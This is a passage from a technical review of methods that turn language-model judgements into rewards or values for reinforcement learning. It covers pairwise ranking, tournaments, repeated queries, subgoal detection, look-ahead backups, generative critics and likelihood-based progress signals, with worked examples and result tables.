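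When GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B provided the rankings, agents rewarded by the change in score learned fastest and reached the highest returns. Using the score itself as the reward usually gave worse results. When Mixtral or Llama-3 8B provided the rankings and was queried once per pair, agents failed in both worlds with doors, however the researchers used the scores.

The results were weaker on three simulated robot tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching a point with an arm, and hopping forward on one leg. On the reaching task, using the change in score as the reward worked better than using the score itself, and nearly matched the task's hand-written reward. On the other two tasks, it was slightly better or about equal when the stronger models were used. Lin and colleagues describe the differences in MuJoCo as insignificant overall.

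With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, the direct score sometimes did better. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the prompt used for the hopping robot, which asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. The weaker models rewarded higher speed, even though the robot only needed to keep moving forward without falling. If they are right, the error was systematic, and the method cannot filter out systematic errors.

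Asking the model repeatedly helped with random errors. In a simulation of the two-door world, Lin and colleagues corrupted correct rankings until only 60% were right, and produced up to ten such copies. Agents trained on one copy earned returns near 0, while those trained on ten came close to the best possible return. Ten independent answers that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority in 63% of cases, a tie in 20% and a wrong majority in 17%. A tie gives no reward, so the reward is wrong in 17% of cases, compared with 40% for a single answer.

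A real model's errors are unlikely to be this independent. If it gets the purpose of a key wrong, it will probably repeat the mistake in all ten answers. But some of Mixtral's errors did vary enough between answers to cancel out. Lin and colleagues queried it five times per pair on four of their tasks, and agents learned faster and reached higher returns than with one answer per pair. The improvement was largest in the world with one door.

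### Ranking from each agent's point of view

When agents work as a team, one may help while another gets in the way. A model then can't clearly tell whether the team's situation has improved, and the method above would give both agents a reward near 0. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead has the language model rank each pair of states once per agent. The prompt labels one agent "ego" and the others "teammate", and the model judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team. Each agent then learns from its own score. Agents with the same role can share a scoring network, since each observation is written from that agent's position.

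In one test environment, two agents must press separate switches to open a door. If each waits to see which switch the other will choose, neither moves. The prompt therefore tells the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. This specifies which policy to assume afterwards, but it may mislead an agent early in training, when its teammate is still acting badly and the best response would be to compensate.

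Agents trained this way learned faster and earned higher returns than agents trained with standard multi-agent methods or with hand-written rewards for each agent, even when smaller, less accurate models supplied the rankings. However, the method needs some information about the task. It extracts the main steps from an attempt that runs until the team succeeds, and that attempt may take a very long time if the team rarely succeeds by chance.

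### Counting wins among whole answers

The simplest way to turn comparisons of whole answers into rewards is to count each answer's wins. *RRC* (Ranking-Based Reward Construction; Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with generative reward models, which are language models trained to compare two answers in writing before choosing one. The usual alternative is to compare each answer with a single reference answer and use the probability of the winning token as the reward.

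That probability is often uninformative once the model has written out its reasoning, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. In a related model that judged one answer at a time, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. Rewards this close to 0 or 1 can separate good answers from bad ones but can't show which of two good answers is better.

Wang and colleagues propose two ways of counting wins. Self-competitive ranking compares the answers sampled for a prompt with each other and gives each answer a reward of 0.1 per win. Anchor-guided ranking compares each answer with a fixed set of answers from an earlier version of the model, called anchors. Fixed anchors keep the standard constant. If the anchors came from the model in training, they would improve along with it, and an answer of the same quality would get a lower reward over time.

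To deal with cycles, the method collects several votes on each pair and gives priority to the clearest results. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The method first ranks A above B, then B above C, which puts A above C despite the 5 to 3 result. The final order A, B, C contradicts 6 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order. Removing this step lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval2, a set of open-ended user requests, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

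The table shows AlpacaEval2 win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training with each reward. The model's win rate was 27.4% before this training.

| Source of the reward | 3B judge | 8B judge | Training time, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model (one score per answer) | 30.5% | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one reference answer | 31.4% | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
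| Wins against the other answers | 36.4% | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against the other answers, 8 votes per pair | 37.8% | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes per pair | 37.5% | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

Another language model picks the winner on AlpacaEval2, so part of the gain could come from the two judges favoring similar answers. But accuracy on mathematics problems, which have definite answers, also rose, from 41.2% with the probability reward to 46.4% with the reward based on wins against the other answers (8B judge, one vote).

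Extra computation does not explain the ranking methods' advantage. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many queries as the ranking methods, its win rate with the 3B judge was 30.1% with averaged probabilities and 32.8% with a majority vote. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining comparisons into a ranking. But it may instead come from the number of opponents, since the ranking methods compare each answer with seven or eight others and the probability method compares it with only one. Averaging an answer's probabilities of beating all the others would show which explanation is right.

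Wang and colleagues' setup also takes more comparisons than comparing all pairs of answers, although they present anchors as needing less computation. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of the eight answers takes 28. With eight answers, using anchors saves comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors. The shorter training time in the table must therefore have another cause.

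Win counts also carry less information about gaps in quality than Wang and colleagues suggest when they argue that a much better answer will win more often. If a judge's comparisons contain no cycles, the win counts for eight answers are always 0, 1, 2, ..., 7, whether the answers are nearly identical or very different. Repairing cycles imposes the same even spacing. GRPO then encourages the top four answers and discourages the bottom four, even when all eight are equally bad. Anchors avoid this, because answers that beat the same anchors get the same reward.

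### Ratings, pairs and triplets in training

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared several judging formats in the same set-up. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 1,000 open-ended user requests, with eight answers per request. The judge was a copy of the same model that did not receive this training. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, either on its own or alongside one or two others. An answer's reward was its average score over all its comparisons. The judge saw each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

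| What the judge sees | Judgements per request | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts | ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One answer | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Each answer beside one randomly chosen answer | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All triplets | at least 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

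(The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for the length of the answers.)

Comparing all pairs beat separate ratings on all three measures. On the hard prompts, the model trained on separate ratings did no better than the untrained one. Triplets gave the best result on those prompts but did slightly worse than pairs on the other two measures. The ArenaHard figures have margins of error of about one or two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

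The formats also differ in the number of judgements, so some of the improvement may come from averaging more scores. In the second row of results, every answer is compared with the same randomly chosen one. This takes 14 judgements, not many more than separate ratings, and improved only slightly on them. A test with 56 separate ratings per request, seven for each answer, would show whether the comparisons themselves helped.

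The judge gives scores even when it compares answers, so this format can also show how much better one answer is than another, unlike a simple choice between the two. For mathematics problems, Aggarwal and colleagues still used separate ratings for each answer, since an answer is correct or incorrect regardless of the others.

### A tournament with fewer comparisons

When the aim is to find the best option, most comparisons between weak candidates are wasted. Kwok and colleagues reduce them with what they call a pivot tournament, which has three stages:

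1. Arrange the N candidates in a random circle and compare each with its neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first place of the prompt and once in the second, which balances the position bias.
2. Choose the k candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with each other. The candidate with the best average result wins.

The number of comparisons is at most

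N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 20 candidates and 3 pivots, the total is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, versus 190 for all pairs. The third stage skips pairs already compared in the circle, so the actual total is 68 to 70.

Each comparison in the tournament gives both candidates an expected score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between the scores into a fraction of a win. The gap can be at most 1, so the clearest possible victory counts as 0.73 of a win, while a gap of 0.1 counts as 0.52. This preserves some information about the size of differences that a simple count of wins would lose, so one clear victory can outweigh several narrow defeats. However, the fractions are not realistic estimates of how often a candidate would win.

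Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench V2, with 20 attempts at each of its 89 tasks. Choosing an attempt at random would succeed 52.64% of the time.

| Method | Pairs compared, whole benchmark | Chosen attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.83% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.17% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.13% |
| All pairs | 13,111 | 67.42% |

Using three pivots scored within 1.3 percentage points of comparing all pairs, with 36% of the comparisons. One pivot achieved most of the gain. The gap between one pivot and all pairs corresponds to fewer than two of the 89 tasks, so the test is too small to determine precisely how many pivots are worth the extra comparisons.

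The same judge can rank possible actions within a single state. Kwok and colleagues had agents propose several actions at each step and used the judge to select one. Raising the number of proposals from one to nine increased the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. The judge can therefore tell better actions from worse ones often enough to help, but at every step of a long task the agent has to generate nine proposals and the judge has to compare them.

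## Combining several estimates: repetition, separate criteria, subgoals and look-ahead

Comparing nine proposed actions at every step takes many queries. A developer could instead use those queries to estimate one step several times, or in several ways, and combine the answers. This works only if the combination method suits the type of error. Repeating a query, for example, reduces random variation but doesn't add information missing from the prompt. More elaborate methods don't always give a better signal. In the benchmark by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, simple prompts consistently outperformed recently published methods for scoring steps.

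### Asking the same question again

Suppose a state has a value of 0.9, and a model's scores for it vary around an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model then has a bias of −0.1 and a variance of 0.04. Averaging K independent scores divides the variance by K but leaves the bias unchanged, so the mean squared error is

bias² + variance / K = 0.01 + 0.04 / K

This gives 0.05 for one score, 0.02 for four and 0.0125 for 16. No number of repeats can bring it below 0.01.

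To choose an action, an agent only needs to rank the actions correctly. If the model underrates every action by 0.1, the ranking stays the same, but a bias towards one action can reverse it. In cell 2 of the corridor, moving right has a value of 0.9 and staying has a value of 0.81. The table shows how often moving right scores higher than staying if the scores are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.2.

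| Scores averaged per action | No bias | Staying overrated by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 42% |
| 4 | 74% | 34% |
| 16 | 90% | 20% |
| 64 | 99% | 4% |

With the biased model, repetition makes the wrong choice more certain.

Kwok and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on scoring coding attempts from Terminal-Bench V2. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered 74.7% of pairs correctly with one expected score per attempt and 77.5% with 16, so repetition removed only about one error in nine. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing gains to biases that recur in every evaluation of the harder examples. On robot videos, averaging eight evaluations removed almost a third of the errors, so random variation probably caused a larger share of the errors there.

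Averaging also helps written scores by reducing ties, because an average of whole numbers can fall between them. With 16 evaluations instead of one, the share of tied comparisons fell from 26.7% to 5.5%. Kwok and colleagues report that a single expected score is as accurate as an average of 16 written scores, but they count the remaining ties as errors. Breaking those ties at random would raise the accuracy of the 16 written scores by almost three percentage points, to roughly that of 16 expected scores.

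Asking a judge again doesn't help when it lacks the necessary information. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares reward signals for web agents on attempts by partly trained agents. A language model that scored progress from the displayed page overestimated it when the page looked plausible but hidden database fields were wrong. Asking the model again would show it the same page, without those fields. A reward calculated from the database matched final success much better.

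### Separate criteria

A question such as "is this attempt correct?" covers several issues at once, and a model may base its answer on whichever one stands out most. For coding attempts, Kwok and colleagues replace it with three narrower questions:

- Does the attempt meet all the requirements of the task?
- Does the output have the expected format?
- Are the logs and tool outputs free of signs of failure?

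Scoring by a single criterion ordered between 75.2% and 76.4% of pairs correctly, while averaging the scores from all three ordered 78.3% correctly. Three criteria also require three times as many evaluations, so repetition may explain part of the gain, but repeating one prompt 16 times reached only 77.5%. This suggests that the criteria produce partly different errors, so averaging across them cancels more error than repeating one prompt. The evidence is thin, since the difference is 0.8 points in a test with 200 attempts.

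An average can also hide a fatal fault. Suppose one attempt scores 18, 18 and 3 out of 20 on three criteria, and another scores 12 on all three. The first has the higher average, 13 against 12, but it fails the task if the 3 means that it missed a requirement. Using the lowest score would avoid this mistake, but the result would depend on a single noisy number. The question about logs can also penalize an agent for an error that it ran into and then repaired.

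Criteria also take work to design. Kwok and colleagues wrote their coding criteria by hand and suggest that future systems could learn criteria or generate them for each domain.

### Scoring many steps in one prompt

A language model that scores every prefix of a 64-step attempt separately must read 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps of text, but only 64 if a single prompt asks for all the scores. Providers can store the processed text of earlier prefixes to avoid much of the rereading, but the single prompt is still simpler and needs only one call.

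It also puts the steps on a common scale. According to Ma and colleagues, a conventional value network gives consistent values even when it receives one state at a time, because it is trained to satisfy the Bellman equation. Language models aren't trained this way, so separate queries about the same attempt can produce inconsistent numbers. Ma and colleagues attribute GVL's failure when the model scored each frame separately to this inconsistency.

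The drawback is that the errors are no longer independent. If the model mistakes a failed grasp for a successful one, its later scores may all build on that mistake, so 30 scores from one prompt contain less independent evidence than 30 scores from separate prompts.

Correlated errors can help when a training method rewards the change from one score to the next, because the error that both scores share cancels. Suppose each score's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the change then has a standard deviation of 0.28 if the two errors are independent, but only 0.09 if their correlation is 0.9.

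An error that grows over time does not cancel. If the error in the model's score grows by 0.02 at each step, every step looks like progress, even one that undoes earlier work. Ma and colleagues found this kind of error when they showed frames in their natural order. Shuffling the frames helps because a frame's position in the prompt no longer depends on when it occurred. The model may still give higher scores to frames that come late in the prompt, but this error is now random with respect to time, so averaging over several shuffles would reduce it. Shuffling suits images better than a log of terminal commands, which is hard to follow out of order.

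### Subgoals and CALM

Asking for a percentage leaves the model to decide what counts as progress. A more definite question is whether the agent has just reached a particular subgoal, such as picking up a key. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, proposed an early method of this kind, called CALM (Credit Assignment with Language Models). It works in three steps:

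1. A language model divides the task into subgoals.
2. The model receives a single transition, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and answers true or false for each subgoal.
3. A program gives the agent an extra reward whenever the model reports that it has reached a subgoal.

Pignatelli and colleagues tested the judgements on KeyRoom, a task in the game environment MiniHack. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The game displays the rooms as a grid of text symbols, and the prompt explains what each symbol means. They collected 256 transitions with a random policy and balanced them so that the agent picks up the key in about a third, unlocks the door in another third and does neither in the rest. A person answered the same prompts to provide the reference labels.

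The researchers varied how much help the models got. They either listed the two subgoals in the prompt or asked the model to find its own, and they showed it either the whole game screen or a 9 × 9 crop around the agent. Precision is the share of reported subgoals that the person also marked, recall is the share of the person's subgoals that the model reported, and F1 combines the two. The last row shows the scores a program would get by reporting a subgoal every time.

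| Model | Subgoals | View | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | listed | whole screen | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | listed | crop | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | its own | whole screen | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | its own | crop | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Always "yes" | – | – | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

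Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that language models are generally effective at recognizing completed subgoals, and compare them with random guessing, which has an F1 of 0.33. But always answering "yes" has an F1 of 0.80, because two thirds of the transitions reached a subgoal. No model beat that score when the prompt listed the subgoals, and the best model using its own subgoals beat it only narrowly.

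False alarms would matter more in training, where few transitions reach a subgoal. When Llama 3 70B chose its own subgoals and was given the whole screen, it reported a subgoal in 66 of the 85 transitions where the person saw none. If one transition in 100 reached a subgoal, that error rate would produce about 80 undeserved rewards for each deserved one. With listed subgoals, the model made only three such errors in 85, but this would still produce about seven undeserved rewards for each deserved one. Some of the apparent errors with self-chosen subgoals may be reasonable, since models often chose subgoals that the person's list did not include, such as walking to an object.

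CALM's form of reward is also risky because it gives a bonus for an event, not for a change in potential, and so doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In a game where the agent can drop a key and pick it up again, it could collect the bonus repeatedly. Using the number of subgoals currently achieved as the potential would prevent this, because dropping the key would subtract as much reward as picking it up adds (with γ = 1). Pignatelli and colleagues did not train an agent on the rewards, so their test shows only how well open models from 2024 could produce them.

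Subgoal rewards are also absent at most steps, although they are denser than a final reward. For example, an agent that walks towards the key gets no reward until it picks the key up.

### One backup in the corridor

Some states are hard to judge because their value depends on events several steps away. Look-ahead evaluates a later state, where the outcome may be clearer, and uses the result to estimate the value of the earlier one. This last calculation is called a backup.

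Suppose a language model gives cells 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95. The true values under the best policy are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the model is most accurate next to the goal. A backup replaces its direct estimate for cell 2 with estimates based on where each action leads. Each one is the immediate reward plus γ times the score of the next cell:

Right: 0 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

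Stay: 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

Left: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The best policy takes the largest of these, so the new value of cell 2 is 0.855, and the error falls from 0.3 to 0.045. A second backup would raise cell 1 from 0.5 to 0.77 (0.9 × 0.855). For the hesitant learner, who moves right half the time and otherwise stays, the new value of cell 2 is the average of 0.855 and 0.54, or 0.698, which is close to the true value of 0.744 under that policy.

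The improvement depends on the model judging cell 3 better than cell 2. If it had scored cell 3 at only 0.3, the backup would have lowered the estimate for cell 2 to 0.54. Taking the largest result also favours any next state that the model overrates. Looking further ahead quickly requires a lot of computation, because three actions at each of three steps lead to 27 possible sequences, so most methods sample a few of them.

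A program also needs a way to find out which state follows an action. It can try the action if the environment has a simulator or can return to an earlier state. Otherwise the language model has to predict the next state, and errors in the prediction add to errors in the score.

### Backups in words

*Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, by Feng and colleagues, uses the same procedure with written evaluations instead of numbers. Conventional reinforcement learning uses both the Monte Carlo estimate, which averages complete runs, and the temporal-difference estimate, which covers only the next step or few steps and adds the estimated value of the state reached, as in the corridor backup.

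In the language version of Monte Carlo, a model reads several complete runs and summarizes what they imply about the starting state. The language version of the temporal-difference estimate is

V(s) ≈ G₁ { G₂ [ d(s, aₙ, rₙ, s′ₙ), V(s′ₙ) ] }

Here V is a written evaluation, and d describes the action, the reward and the next state in sample n. G₂ and G₁ are prompts to a language model. G₂ combines the description with the evaluation of the next state, instead of adding the reward to the discounted value. G₁ merges the results from several samples, instead of averaging them.

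In cell 2, the description of one sample might be "the agent moves right to cell 3 and gets no reward", and the evaluation of cell 3 might be "the goal is one step away". G₂ could combine them into "moving right brings the goal within one step". For another sample, its output might be "staying delays the reward without any benefit". G₁ could then combine these outputs into an evaluation that cell 2 is promising as long as the agent moves right. Unlike the number 0.698, this evaluation includes a reason and a suggested action.

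In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and colleagues say the language Monte Carlo estimate has no estimation bias because it uses complete runs, but they note that the model has difficulty summarizing very different runs. The summary may still introduce bias, because a model may leave out a rare disaster or give too much weight to a vivid one, whereas an arithmetic mean weights every run equally.

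Feng and colleagues tested short look-ahead in two text-based mazes, using GPT-4o mini without training it. After each possible move, a random policy continued for a few steps, and the model evaluated the resulting position. The model combined the evaluations from several such samples for each move, then chose a move. The table shows the average reward over 30 starting positions, where values closer to zero are better.

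| Method | Double T maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a move directly | −27.29 | −27.05 |
| Evaluate each move without look-ahead, then choose | −18.33 | −33.57 |
| 1 sample, 3 steps ahead | −17.85 | −20.85 |
| 4 samples, 1 step ahead | −17.48 | −12.65 |
| 4 samples, 3 steps ahead | −12.74 | −15.09 |
| 8 samples, 3 steps ahead | −11.19 | −12.23 |

Written evaluations without look-ahead helped in one maze and apparently hurt in the other, though results there varied widely. Look-ahead improved on direct choice in both mazes. More samples generally helped, but looking further ahead did not always help, perhaps because the position after three random moves can be a poor indication of how good the original choice was. Most reported margins of error are between 3 and 8 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The method also takes a lot of compute, since one decision with four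 possible moves and eight samples per move requires 32 evaluations, plus the calls that combine them.

Prompting was less successful at Breakthrough, a game in which each player tries to get a pawn across the board. Feng and colleagues used an uncommon 5 × 5 version and asked models which side had the advantage. They took the reference answers from repeated simulated games. The best prompted model was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write evaluations by the temporal-difference method, and trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce them. The trained model was right more than 85% of the time on test positions. Looking eight steps ahead instead of four gave better results on positions used in training but slightly worse ones on new positions.

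### Critics that reason before they score

A value network, which *VinePPO* tested, is also called a critic. Developers usually make one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts tokens with a layer that outputs a single number. This critic reads an unfinished answer and estimates its value in one pass, without writing any reasoning. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that one pass may be too little computation, so they train a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score.

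The argument comes from complexity theory. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, has a fixed number of layers, so under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that need few sequential steps. Some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, no one-pass critic can represent those functions exactly, and adding parameters doesn't help. Written reasoning adds sequential steps, since each new token can build on the earlier ones.

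This proves a limit for specially constructed tasks, not for ordinary mathematics problems. The theory also allows reasoning to grow with the size of the problem, while Shan and colleagues capped their critic's reasoning at 1,024 tokens. Their experiments are therefore more informative than the theory. The team trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often Qwen3-8B-Base would solve mathematics problems from a given point. The one-pass critics had similar errors at every size, and their accuracy varied sharply between training runs. The generative critics were more accurate at every size, improved as they got larger, and varied less between runs.

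Because value depends on the policy, the prompt also gives the size of the model that is solving the problem and its average success rate, which was 29% at first. The critic has to judge the difficulty of the problem, infer the solver's ability from the unfinished solution, and look for progress, errors or confusion. It then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which a program divides by ten.

Training has three stages. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. Next, reinforcement learning improves its estimates while the solver stays fixed. In the last stage, the solver and the critic train together, so that the critic can keep up as the solver improves. In the second and third stages, the critic's reward for an estimate v is

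1 − (r − v)²

where r is 1 if the answer turned out to be correct and 0 if not. This rewards honest probabilities. If the solver succeeds 30% of the time, an estimate of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while 0 earns 0.70 and 0.5 earns 0.75.

The table shows the mean squared error against success rates measured over 16 continuations from each point.

| Critic | With information about the solver | Without it |
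|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone did not produce accurate values. The largest gain over GPT-5 came from training on the solver's actual results. Skipping the imitation stage raised the final error only to 0.056, although the length of the critic's reasoning then fluctuated more. These results support training a critic, but they give little evidence about whether reasoning first improves a prompted score. Even the best error, 0.051, corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, a small part of which comes from noise in the measured success rates.

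The generative critic was also better at choosing the next part of a solution. When Shan and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same point, it more often gave its highest score to the one with the highest measured success rate.

| Continuations | Chance | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

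The generative critic also generalized better to unfamiliar problems. Its error was 20% lower than the one-pass critic's on problems like those in training, and 49% lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

During joint training, the program splits each solution into segments of about 120 tokens, and the critic estimates a value at the start of each one. The advantage of a segment, before rescaling, is the final reward minus that value. Suppose a solution has a value of 0.6 until a mistake lowers it to 0.1, and the final answer is wrong. The segment with the mistake gets −0.6, and the segments after it get only −0.1. A correct segment just before the mistake also gets about −0.6, but this penalty cancels out over many attempts, because solutions that succeed from the same point are more common and give that segment +0.4.

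Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, which uses a one-pass critic, and 50.2% for GRPO, which uses no critic. Two more runs of VC-PPO reached 51.2% and 50.9%, so the lead over the best VC-PPO run is only 0.7 points, and the paper reports just one run with the generative critic. Most of the gain came from two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and there was none on the easier MATH 500. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as with a one-pass critic and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. Shan and colleagues estimate that scoring five points per solution instead of about 33 would lower the computation to 2.1 times that of GRPO, but they did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

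## Signals taken from a model without asking it to judge

The critic that Shan and colleagues trained writes out its reasoning before each value estimate. Other methods skip the judgement and use numbers that a model computes anyway, such as the probabilities it gives to actions or answers and the activations inside its layers. One older approach measures how closely a situation matches a description of the goal, and another has a model write the reward function as a program. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues count several of these among the dense signals they compare with prompting. Most of these signals require something a prompt doesn't, such as a known answer or access to the model's weights.

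### The ratio between a trained model and its reference

Reinforcement learning makes some actions more likely and others less likely. If training raised an action's probability, the action probably tended to lead to reward. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* turns this into a score called progress advantage:

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model from which training started, and β is a positive constant.

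The score equals an advantage if training solved a particular problem. Many training methods penalize a model for moving away from its reference, so it maximizes its reward minus β log(π/π_ref), added up over all steps. In a single state, the best policy therefore maximizes

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

where the sum runs over the actions and Q(s,a) is the expected future reward minus future penalties. Without the penalty, the policy would always take the best action. With it, the solution is

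π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − β log Z(s)

Substituting the solution into the sum gives the highest achievable total, β log Z(s). This is the state's value, V(s), under the penalized objective, so the right-hand side is Q(s,a) − V(s).

For example, suppose the reference model picks each of the three actions in cell 2 of the corridor equally often, and β is 0.1. If we ignore later penalties, the action values are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and V(s) is 0.836.

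| Action in cell 2 | Reference probability | Trained probability | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.333 | 0.630 | +0.064 |
| Stay | 0.333 | 0.256 | −0.026 |
| Left | 0.333 | 0.114 | −0.107 |

The scores differ by 0.09 and 0.081, the same amounts as the action values. Unlike ordinary advantages, the scores don't average to zero under the trained policy, because V(s) includes the penalty.

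Earlier research used the same ratio as an estimate of the reward. That works for plain text, where the next state is the old text plus one token. When a tool or a user can respond in different ways, the formula for the reward contains extra terms that can't be computed from the two models. Treating the ratio as an estimate of the advantage avoids this problem because Q(s,a) averages over the possible responses.

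The derivation assumes that the trained model is the exact optimum of the penalized objective, and that π_ref is the reference used in training and gives every action some probability. The paper concedes that outsiders can rarely check the first assumption, because developers don't publish enough about their training. Q(s,a) also refers to the rewards used in training, so applying the score to a new task, such as changing flight bookings, assumes that those rewards favoured the behaviour the task requires.

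Some training methods use clipping instead of an explicit penalty to limit how far probabilities can move. The paper proves that if every ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities stays within a small ε of 1, the trained model's divergence from the reference is at most about ε²/2. The two models therefore stay close, but the derivation requires the stronger condition that the trained model is the optimum of the penalized objective. Clipping also usually limits the change within one round of training, so a model can still move far from its starting point over many rounds.

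To test the score, the researchers sampled eight attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks and kept the attempt with the highest score. The average success rate rose from 33.1% to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. A perfect selector would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%. Most of the gain came from online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, the selected attempts did no better than a single attempt in which the model always chose its most probable token. The results also depend on the rule for combining token scores into an attempt score. The researchers chose the best rule for each task, although they report that a single fixed rule still beat the competing methods.

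A controlled experiment tested how much the choice of reference matters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference, and then used the ratio to select one of 128 attempts at each of 64 test puzzles. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game without randomness, selection with the true reference found a successful attempt every time. With the model's base version as the reference, which is often the only option for people working with released models, selection beat random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, the choice of reference made little difference, and selection stayed far from perfect. The ratio scores the agent's choices, so it can't distinguish a well-played attempt that succeeded from one that failed through bad luck.

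The ratio was less useful in mathematics. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, sampled four continuations at each paragraph of a solution and kept the one with the highest score. Across three models, accuracy on the MATH500 problem set was 63.5% when the score was the ratio between the trained model and its base version, compared with 66.1% when the continuation was chosen at random.

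### The likelihood of a known answer

When the correct answer to a training question is known, a model can measure progress by how easily it could now produce that answer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this idea to train agents that answer hard questions by searching documents. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model reads the attempt so far and computes the average log-probability ℓ of the correct answer's tokens. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and the value of the state after k tool calls is

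V(S_k) = log(d₀ / d_k)

The credit for a tool call is the change in this value, log(d_k / d_{k+1}). Halving the gap gives a credit of log 2, or 0.69, at any point in the search. With the raw log-probability, a drop in the gap from 5.1 to 5.0 would get the same credit as a drop from 0.2 to 0.1, although the second halves the gap.

The table shows a made-up search. The probability is the typical probability per token of the correct answer.

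| Tool call | Probability afterwards | Gap d | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.7% | 5.0 | – |
| Search returns a list of links | 0.7% | 5.0 | 0 |
| Agent opens a relevant document | 9% | 2.5 | +0.69 |
| Agent opens a second one | 67% | 0.5 | +1.61 |
| Agent opens a misleading page | 41% | 1.0 | −0.69 |

The credits add up to log(5/1), or 1.61, whatever happens in between, so an agent can't increase the total with pointless calls. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping with γ = 1. But shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply here, because the potential is not zero at the end.

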